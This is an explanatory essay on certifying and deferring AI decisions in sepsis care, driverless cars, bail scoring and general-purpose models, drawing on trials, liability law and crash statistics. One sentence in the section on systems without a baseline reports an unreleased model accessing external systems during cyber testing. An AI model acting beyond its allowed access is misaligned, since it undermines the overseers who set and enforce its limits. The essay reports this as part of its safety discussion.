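Doctors in the United States can legally prescribe an approved drug to patients outside the group it was approved for. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), estimated that such prescribing accounted for 21% of the use of common drugs in 2001. About three quarters of that use had little or no scientific support.

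Prescribing drugs outside their approved uses can be harmful. In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (2016), Eguale and colleagues found that 11.8% of prescriptions in a Quebec primary care network were off-label. There were 19.7 adverse drug events per 10,000 person-months with these prescriptions and 12.5 with the others. The patients may have differed in other ways, so off-label prescribing may not explain the whole difference.

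Regulators don't check individual prescriptions, but the FDA limits what companies can promote, insurers may refuse to pay, and hospital pharmacies can set their own rules. Clinicians also have to judge who belongs in the approved group, and they can disagree about what a phrase such as "high risk of death" means. In ADDRESS, a trial meant for low-risk patients, about one in eight patients had a score that the US label gave as an example of high risk.

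Comparable figures for treatment software are scarce, but software could make this easier to monitor. A sepsis policy could withhold recommendations for children and for patients who aren't receiving norepinephrine, and log every attempt to use it for them. It could not detect an exclusion that depends on information missing from the record. Patients can also leave the approved group without anyone noticing, for example when their kidney function declines between renewals of a prescription.

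The AI Act will require hospitals to use high-risk systems according to their instructions and to monitor them. In the United States, the FDA asked for public comment in September 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI devices after release. Utah depends heavily on Doctronic's own data, which the company sends in monthly reports. Once physicians stop authorising every renewal, the main independent check would be the 10% sample of renewals. If one renewal in 1,000 were unsafe, 10,000 renewals would include about ten unsafe ones, and the sample would miss all ten about a third of the time.

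## Clinicians' use of a policy that sometimes defers

A certificate or a regulator can determine where a policy may make recommendations, but clinicians decide what to do with them. In the invented hospital, the combined policy saves its 18 lives among the 150 patients in state B for whom clinicians would have chosen a different treatment. If clinicians accept the recommendation for a random half of those patients, it saves nine. If a data error leads the policy to recommend a dangerous dose, the patient is safe only if a clinician notices. When the policy defers because the records contain too few similar patients, a clinician may take the blank screen as a sign that all is well.

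Several experiments have studied how doctors respond to treatment advice for sepsis. They used written cases or a mannequin, so they measured doctors' decisions, not patients' survival.

### How far recommendations change doses

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested the AI Clinician's advice on 86 intensive care doctors, 31 of them consultants. The team included some of the system's developers. Each doctor reviewed 16 past patients on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour.

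For some patients, the doctor saw only the medical data. For others, the screen also showed the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those recommendations with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

| Added to the medical data | Average shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
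|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant with AI advice but not with other doctors' doses. The measure counts a change in either direction as positive, so chance differences between doctors would produce some shift even if the advice had no influence. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than 90 millilitres an hour. It could still matter, because the two groups in ARISE FLUIDS differed by only about 46 millilitres an hour over the first day.

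Adding an explanation made no clear difference. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of the AI Clinician's patient state. That might help a doctor judge whether the patient belonged in that state, but not whether the recommended dose was better than another. Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the advice more closely, so doctors' ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it changes what they do.

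Doses varied less from doctor to doctor when the recommended dose was lower than what unaided doctors chose, and more when it was higher. Nobody knows the right doses for these patients, so the experiment cannot show whether the changes in dose would have helped them.

### Whether doctors stop dangerous advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so the results don't measure how often the AI Clinician gives dangerous advice.

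Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme underdoses or overdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. The researchers then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that the colleague would usually have rejected the unsafe recommendation, but they did not test this. Doctors with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for more experienced doctors, so they might be less well protected against unsafe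 recommendations on a night shift with no senior doctor nearby.

The nurse also tried up to three times, following a script, to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted advice they had meant to stop.

Suppose that five in every 100 recommendations were unsafe and that doctors responded as they did in the simulation. They would stop about four of the five unsafe recommendations and 28 of the 95 safe ones, so most of the advice they rejected would be safe. Real errors may also be harder to spot than those in the simulation, because Festor and colleagues deliberately chose extreme doses. A false certificate for giving fluid alone would lead to an ordinary-looking recommendation, and to reject it, a clinician would have to trust the patient's mottled skin over the software.

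A policy can improve on present care only by recommending something clinicians would not have done, so useful advice can also look wrong to them. The policy would change nothing if clinicians accepted only suggestions that agreed with their own views. For *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues interviewed nine intensive care clinicians and nurses at three London hospitals, who preferred suggestions of that kind.

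Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, used eye-tracking glasses on 19 of the doctors in the simulated ward. Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations, against 704 when it was safe). They did not clearly pay more attention to the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. The same explanations appeared with safe and unsafe advice, so reading them more carefully might not have helped doctors tell the two apart.

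### Poor advice in difficult cases

A policy can be better than clinicians on average and still give poor advice in the cases they find hardest. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a model that finds the 100 most similar cases in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On 6,928 test patients, its policy had a higher estimated value than clinicians' practice. Among patients for whom the plausible treatments differed widely, the estimate slightly favoured the clinicians.

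The researchers then asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose treatments in four to six complex written cases. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and the third saw one to three options to avoid. Every physician also handled one case without advice. Five sepsis specialists had rated all the possible treatments beforehand, and the researchers counted those with the top rating as optimal.

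| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. When the advice was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan. Some said the advice made them think harder about the patient. But they also chose the exact treatment recommended about 19 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did, and this increase did not clearly differ between good and poor advice.

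These results offer an argument against deferral. If weak advice prompts physicians to reconsider, hiding it could make their decisions worse. But the improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). The specialists' ratings are also a poor test of a policy meant to improve on expert practice, because a treatment that was better than the experts realised would count as a mistake. For now, the case for deferring where a policy does badly seems stronger.

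In all these experiments, the system either gave advice or was absent, so none of them tested how doctors react when a system that usually gives advice makes no recommendation. Researchers could test this by showing some doctors a blank screen and others the reason for the deferral, such as "too few similar patients".

### The AI Clinician at the bedside

Imperial College London planned to introduce the AI Clinician in stages. The first study, XP1, ran the system in shadow mode, processing current patients' data without influencing their care. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the system this way in two National Health Service (NHS) trusts and compare its recommendations with the treatment patients received. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the researchers presented batches of patient data to off-duty intensive care clinicians.

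Shadow mode can reveal missing data, faulty connections to the hospital's records and recommendations that clinicians consider dangerous. It cannot show how patients would fare under the policy, because nobody acts on its recommendations.

Imperial planned XP2 to test whether the system could run in real time in working intensive care units, in preparation for a large randomised trial. The system would run on bedside computers in four units, three at Imperial's own trust and one at University College London Hospitals. Imperial expected 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. Only senior doctors could take part, and patients had to be in the first 24 hours of sepsis with no limits on their treatment.

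Imperial does not appear to have published results from either study. A June 2026 copy of the registry entry, AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, lists the study's status as unknown. The entry, last updated in February 2023, gives June 2023 as the planned completion date. The American registry uses "unknown" when a study has passed its completion date and the sponsor has not confirmed its status for two years, so the status does not show whether XP2 took place.

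XP2 had no control group, so even a successful study would not have shown that the AI Clinician saves lives. Eight years after the system was published, the public evidence on how doctors use its advice still comes from simulated decisions.

### Whether clinicians keep their skills

When a combined policy defers, clinicians provide the standard of care. If they lose skill by relying on the policy in other states, care in the deferred states will be worse than the analyst's baseline.

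The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

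*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers suggested that constant use of such tools can make clinicians less motivated and less focused, according to Scientific American.

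Budzyń and colleagues did not randomise the timing, so changes in the kinds of patients or the season, as well as in the doctors' skill, could have contributed to the fall in detection. The Hospitalist adds that detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts. The published interval matches one calculated as if all 1,443 examinations were independent. Examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

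A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It found no clear loss in how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
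|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In an analysis that allowed for differences between doctors but not between patients, the odds of finding a polyp were about the same before and after the AI period for both experienced and less experienced doctors. However, the interval for experienced doctors runs from 24% lower odds to 12% higher, so a moderate loss is possible. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

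The two studies also addressed different questions. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients but not others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might therefore disappear once doctors stop using the software. Clinicians using a combined policy would be in the Polish doctors' position, switching between advice and their own judgement during the same shift.

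Finding a polyp is a visual task, so we can't predict from either study how treatment decisions in septic shock would change. A policy that defers more than 95% of the time, as Decision Points RL did for low blood pressure, would also leave clinicians with plenty of practice. But even a small decline in their performance could matter, because most patients are in the deferred states. In the invented hospital, states A and C have 110 deaths under standard care. If those deaths rose by about 16%, the increase would cancel out the 18 lives saved in state B.

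### Using the clinician's intended treatment

A policy that defers in some states does so on the assumption that the clinician's judgement is worth following there. A policy can also use that judgement as information in every state. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, studied rules that use both the patient's record and the treatment the clinician intends to give. They proved that the best such rule is at least as good as both the clinician and the best rule based on the record alone.

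The rules that can use the clinician's intention include always doing what the clinician intends, and ignoring the intention and following the record. The best rule in this collection therefore cannot be worse than either of them.

A policy that sometimes defers can do better than both clinicians alone and a policy that never defers. In the mottled-skin example, 10,000 patients shared a recorded state, and clinicians did better than any fixed treatment because they could see the patients' skin. Suppose a second state also has 10,000 patients, of whom 25% would die with fluid alone and 20% with a vasopressor. Clinicians give each treatment to half of these patients, for reasons unrelated to their prognosis.

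| Rule | Deaths, mottled-skin state | Deaths, second state | Deaths, both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 19.6% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Best rule using only the record | 20.4% | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| Best rule using the record and the intention | 19.6% | 20.0% | 19.8% |

The best rule here follows the clinician's intention in the mottled-skin state and gives everyone in the second state a vasopressor. A combined policy that deferred in the first state and acted in the second would treat patients the same way, so deferral is a special case of using the clinician's intention.

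To find this rule, an analyst has to know how patients would fare on the treatment their clinician did not choose. Hospital records alone cannot provide this, but they can in combination with a trial. Suppose a trial in the mottled-skin state shows that 22% of all patients would die on fluid alone, or 2,200 of the 10,000. In the records, 710 patients died among the 5,900 whose clinicians chose fluid. The other 1,490 deaths must therefore come from the 4,100 patients for whom clinicians chose a vasopressor:

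1,490 / 4,100 = 36.3%

Only 30.4% of those patients died on the vasopressor, so the clinicians were right to choose it for them. The trial doesn't need to record anyone's intentions, but its patients must be similar to those in the records. A valid instrumental variable could replace the trial.

The clinician's intention adds information only if it depends on facts that were not recorded. The method is therefore useful when clinicians act on something missing from the data, which is also the situation that causes the most trouble for policies learned from records.

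The theorem compares the true best rules, but an analyst has only estimates of them. Splitting each state by the clinician's intention leaves fewer patients in each comparison. The method also assumes that clinicians keep forming intentions as they did when the data were collected. Festor and colleagues had doctors commit to a dose before seeing any advice, so collecting intentions is possible, at least in a simulation. But if clinicians started entering quick guesses because they expected the software to correct them, the recorded intentions would lose the information that made them valuable.

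### Who carries the legal risk

A doctor may have a legal reason to reject an unusual recommendation even when they believe it is right. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) examined how American malpractice law applies depending on whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is right, and whether the doctor follows it.

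A doctor is likely to be liable in only two of the resulting eight cases. In one, the doctor rejects correct advice to give standard care, and the patient is harmed. In the other, the doctor follows incorrect advice to depart from standard care. A doctor who rejects correct advice to depart from standard care is unlikely to be liable, even though the patient does worse. The doctor's safest course is therefore to use AI to confirm decisions that fit existing practice. Price and colleagues expected this to change if following AI advice became part of the standard of care.

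The problem remains even when a policy is clearly better on average. In state B, 24 of every 100 patients die under the learned policy and 30 under standard care. If the policy's treatment is unusual, the families of the 24 could argue that the doctor departed from accepted practice, which the families of the 30 could not. A family would also have to prove that the treatment caused the death. That would be hard if the policy lowers mortality, but a doctor may not want to rely on it in court.

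Jurors may be more sympathetic than this analysis suggests. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor more reasonable for following AI advice to give the standard dose. Rejecting AI advice to give a non-standard dose offered no comparable protection. These were brief online judgements, though, and expert witnesses and a judge would influence the jury in a real case.

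The law has also begun to rely less on custom when judging doctors. Under the American Law Institute's 2024 standard, which courts are free to reject, a doctor who followed a policy supported by a good trial would have a stronger defence. A doctor who ignored the policy might have a weaker one, because following custom is not always enough. A certificate based only on hospital records would be easier to challenge than a trial, because an expert witness could point to unmeasured confounding.

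In England, where Imperial planned its bedside studies, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the treatment, even if most doctors would choose another. This leaves more room for unusual care, but a newly learned policy may not yet have that support.

European law has shifted some of the risk towards developers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient harmed by defective software can seek compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive leaves the rules for judging a doctor's conduct to national law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI.

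Sharing liability with developers also fits a moral argument. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) use the AI Clinician to ask who is accountable when a patient is harmed. People are usually responsible for a decision only if they control it and understand it well enough. A clinician can reject the AI Clinician's advice but does not control how the system reaches it, and often cannot find out. Habli and colleagues conclude that developers and safety engineers should share accountability.

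They also describe a dilemma in which the system adds little if clinicians work out their own answer every time, but clinicians give up control if they accept its advice without doing so. Many physicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues instead used the advice to revise their own plans. Deferral makes this more practical, because a clinician who sees fewer than three recommendations per stay, as with Decision Points RL, has time to examine each one and record a reason for accepting or rejecting it. That record could help the doctor in court, or help a patient's lawyer if it shows that the doctor rejected good advice without explanation.

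## Whether the same rule can govern other high-stakes AI

In general terms, the rule behind the combined policy is to let an AI system decide only where there is good evidence that it does better than present practice, and to leave every other decision to whoever makes it now. Transport regulators, courts and AI companies also have to choose where to let software decide, but their situations differ from a hospital's in ways that affect whether the rule works.

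### What the rule assumes

To apply the rule, the system or someone supervising it must recognise which situation it is in. A sepsis policy reads the patient's state from the record, but a car has to infer from its sensors whether the cones ahead close its lane. Someone must also have an unconfounded measure of how well current practice works in that situation. A limit on use is only as reliable as the evidence for it. Regulators restricted drotrecogin alfa to sicker patients, for example, but a later trial found no benefit in them either.

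Whoever takes over from the system needs enough time to act and enough recent practice to act well. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that such practice is not guaranteed. Conditions must also stay close to those in which researchers collected the evidence, and that includes the software, which developers keep changing. Finally, the operator has to keep the system within its limits, even when exceeding them would bring in more customers.

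### Automated driving

For driverless cars, the closest equivalent to a list of certified states is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is meant to drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In California, a state permit sets the area where they may drive, and local officials will be able to close areas to them during emergencies under rules described in *Driverless cars can now get citations* (ABC7 News, 2026).

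The evidence on driverless cars is much better than the evidence for any sepsis policy, because the cars' own driving can be measured, while a sepsis policy's value has to be estimated from clinicians' decisions. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same cities. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because until June 2025 companies had to report minor scrapes that most drivers would never mention.

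| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' (95% interval 60% to 75%). The mix of cities does not explain this, since applying each city's human rate to Waymo's mileage there still gives a 67% reduction. But the two crashes in Austin are compatible with anything from about 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many, so a strict version of the rule would not have certified the cars there.

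Fatal crashes are too rare to compare over 50 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.1 over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have none about a third of the time.

Regulators require far less evidence than this before they allow a new system on the road. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that a company must test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for deployment. A car that crashed twice as often as human drivers would still have about a two-in-three chance of finishing one of those phases without a police-reportable crash. To rule out a crash rate as high as that of human drivers, a company would need about 740,000 miles without such a crash.

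Measuring present practice is harder than it sounds. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while the benchmark that Waymo publishes is 6.71. Waymo's figure allows for unreported crashes, which raises it by a factor of about 1.5, and gives more weight to the busier areas where its cars drive. Waymo does far better in both comparisons, with 76% fewer injury crashes in one and 90% fewer in the other. However, a rival with three injury crashes per million miles would look more than twice as dangerous as human drivers by the lower benchmark and less than half as dangerous by the higher one. Rivals can't yet be compared at all, because IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where Teoh works.)

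Some bias remains even when the comparison uses real driving. Nobody randomises trips between driverless and ordinary cars, and Waymo's benchmark does not adjust for time of day. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people could be injured. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a system safe.

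Neither comparison covers freeways, where Waymo's cars later began to drive. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks. Incidents of this kind in May 2026 were followed by restrictions and corrective actions, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, cited in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. In November, three more Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and the department barred the company from the state's freeways until it shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these events, but a limit that excludes closed lanes only works if the car can tell that a lane is closed.

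Software updates raise a similar problem. Federal investigators are examining whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Crash rates are a poor way to detect this kind of fault, because a car can illegally pass many school buses without hitting anyone.

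Handing control to a person is also harder on a road than in a hospital. Cars with partial automation need a driver who is ready to take over at any moment, but IIHS warns that drivers' attention fades because supervising is monotonous, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so if it reaches its limits on a freeway, it may have to stop there, which is dangerous. Deferral therefore works best before the trip, when the company can choose another route or decline the ride.

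### Pre-trial release

Many American judges see a risk score before deciding whether to release an arrested person until trial. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues looked for improvements to the scoring rules in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, 2021). Their method departs from an existing rule only if it can limit the probability of making outcomes worse.

The county's rules are simple enough to apply by hand. One rule flags people at higher risk of committing a new violent crime. A person gets two points for a current violent offence (three if they are 20 or younger), one for a pending charge, one for a past conviction, and one or two for past violent convictions. Four or more points trigger the flag, and the system recommends cash bail. For most other people, the system uses separate scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of any new crime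 to recommend either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The judge makes the decision.

Here the baseline rule is known exactly, whereas a hospital has to estimate what its clinicians do. But because the rule is fixed, everyone with four points gets the flag, and there are no records of similar people who were scored and not flagged. Without that overlap, importance sampling would have to divide by zero. The researchers also had a randomised trial of 1,891 cases before one judge, who saw the scores in 948 of them. They can use it to estimate the effect of providing the scores, but not the effect of changing them.

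Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore work out the range of outcomes that the data and some stated assumptions allow, then choose the rule with the best worst case. In a simplified, invented example, 5% of people with three points, who get no flag, commit a new violent crime. The analyst assumes that one more point changes this rate by at most two percentage points, so the rate among people with four points would be between 3% and 7% without a flag. If their rate with a flag is 6%, removing it would, in the worst case, lead to one more violent crime per 100 people.

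Whether that is an improvement depends on how the county weighs one violent crime against recommending cash bail for 100 people. The real results depended on the same judgement. The method classified more people as lower risk when the researchers gave a violent crime a low enough weight, and kept the existing rule when they gave it a high one. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the bail recommendation, with only 109 of the 1,891 cases having led to a new violent crime.

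In septic shock, nearly everyone agrees that survival matters most. Certifying a release rule, by contrast, requires agreement on how much jail is justified to prevent a given amount of crime. That judgment cannot come from data, and a county could gain or lose the certificate by changing it.

Deferring is easy in this case because the old rule remains in use, so nobody has to take over within seconds or keep up a skill. But deferring also preserves any faults in the old rule, and that rule changes over time. The framework that turns scores into recommendations has changed since Dane County introduced it, so a guarantee of doing no worse than the earlier version would give little assurance about the present one.

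### What counts as a state for a general-purpose model

The AI Clinician could assign every patient to one of 750 groups because it had the same 48 numbers for each one. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text or image. An operator could group requests by topic, such as questions about drug doses, but two requests on the same topic can differ in wording, in what the user left out or in an attached photograph. Abstention methods such as the one by Sawarni and colleagues assume a fixed set of measurements for each person, so they can't be applied directly to open-ended conversation.

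Small differences like these can change a model's answer, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next one will be correct. A model with an independent 3% chance of failing on each try would answer only about 86% of questions correctly on all five of five tries.

Approving some questions and excluding others would not help with scattered errors like these, though asking each question several times and comparing the answers might. If the errors were concentrated in requests an operator could recognise, such as those that depend on an image, the operator could exclude those requests. Finding such a pattern would take repeated tests with varied wording.

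An operator can also narrow the task until it has recognisable states again. The prescription system in Utah talks to patients through a chatbot, but it can only renew a drug from a fixed list or pass the case to a physician. Researchers could compare its results with ordinary care drug by drug, which would be impossible for a chatbot that answered any medical question. However, this gives up much of what makes a general-purpose model useful.

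### Better on average, and permission to act

AI systems can outperform doctors by a wide margin in tests of diagnosis. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

The size of that lead depends on what the system is compared with, because the physicians couldn't consult colleagues or textbooks. A hospital doctor can look things up and ask a specialist, so the right baseline for a hospital is the whole team.

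An average also doesn't identify the cases in which the system should decide. Suppose that, in 100 hard cases, a system gets 85 right and physicians get 20 right. Deferring to the physicians on the 15 cases the system missed could correct anywhere from none to all of them, depending on which 20 the physicians got right. Researchers would need to compare the two case by case and then find a way to recognize, before the correct diagnosis is known, the cases where the physicians do better.

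Diagnosis is also only part of care. A system with permission to act would order tests that carry risks and start treatments, and its score on published cases does not measure how patients would fare afterwards. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* limits its claim about diagnosis to "research settings". The diagnostic result is a strong reason to run trials in hospitals, stronger than any retrospective estimate of a sepsis policy's value.

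### When there is no baseline, or other people bear the harm

Some AI systems do things that nobody did before, so there is no current practice to compare them with. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The danger comes partly from how capable the model is, so whether it did this better than a human expert is the wrong test.

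Companies have used absolute standards for such risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* barred the company from deploying a model above a "High" capability threshold until safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risks. By August 2026, the company was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek. A safety case, another kind of certificate, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Waymo's safety cases for its cars explain the driving system, how it is tested and the test results.

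A safety case can combine tests, engineering limits and plans for handling failures, so it can cover harms that have never happened. A statistical certificate can't cover those harms because it needs recorded outcomes, but it does have a stated error rate. The strength of a safety case depends on whether the people who wrote it thought of the right hazards. Waymo says it makes a safety case before releasing each configuration of its software, and its cars still drove into closed lanes. A company that reviews its own safety case also has a commercial reason to accept it, so outside review matters more for a safety case than for a calculation that anyone with the data can repeat.

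The medical analogy is also weaker when one person benefits and another bears the risk. A patient in septic shock receives the benefits of her treatment and bears its risks. A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless taxi, but it also endangers cyclists who did not choose it. When a judge releases someone, that person benefits, but a stranger may become a victim. An average of everyone's outcomes can improve while one of these groups does worse, so a certificate should report each group's outcomes separately. Teoh and colleagues reported crashes involving cyclists separately, but there were only three, so their interval ran from 62% fewer than human drivers to almost four times as many.

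Software can also make the same mistake in many places at once, which doctors seldom do. Three Waymos entered the same closure on Highway 101, and a faulty update could affect thousands of cars overnight. An operator can limit this risk by releasing each update to a small part of the fleet first.

### The cost of deferring

Deferring to present practice is only as safe as that practice, which can be very bad. Waymo estimates that at more than four million miles a week, its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, suspending the service for a year would lead to about 45 more such crashes, assuming that people made the same trips in ordinary cars. It would also lead to roughly 650 more injury crashes of any severity by Waymo's benchmarks, or about 250 by the rates Teoh and colleagues found. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025)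 reports an analysis by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin and presents such figures as a public health breakthrough. Injuries that happen because of a delay count just as much as injuries caused by a driverless car, even though the people hurt are harder to identify.

Waymo could not have collected its current evidence on Austin and cyclists if regulators had required proof for each city and each type of road user before allowing driverless cars. The early data in Austin could not rule out that Waymo's cars were much worse than human drivers. By June 2026 the company had driven 21 million miles in the city, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. The figures for cyclists improved in the same way, with nine injury crashes across all its cities where the benchmark predicted 65.

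The argument is stronger still where people have no access to care. A diagnostic system that is right 80% of the time could do a great deal of good in a district without a doctor. The rule allows its use if the baseline is the care those patients now get, which may be none. A health service would be wrong to require that the system first beat a teaching hospital. The service would still need evidence from similar places, because a remote clinic may not offer the tests the system requires.

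Supporters of faster deployment can also point to the invented hospital. The learned policy, used everywhere, saved a net eight lives per 1,000 patients despite the harm in state C. If the hospital treats 1,000 patients a year and defers everywhere for three years while it certifies each state, 24 more patients die than would have under the imperfect policy.

That reasoning assumes the hospital already knows that the policy is better on average. Showing a fall in mortality from 20.0% to 19.2% would take about 39,000 patients in each group, while showing the benefit in state B alone would take 855 in each. The harm in state C offsets much of the benefit in the average, so certifying the policy for state B alone would start saving lives sooner.

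Driving is different because the reduction in crashes is large and, with enough miles, appears in every city. An overall comparison can establish it fairly quickly, and demanding separate proof for every kind of street would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. A regulator could allow driverless cars on similar streets once the average result is clear, and keep stricter rules for obviously different conditions, such as snow or freeways. Testing with safety drivers and small fleets could then provide the missing evidence at lower risk. Neither Waymo's published comparison nor the study by Teoh and colleagues can show whether California's freeway ban prevents more injuries than it causes.
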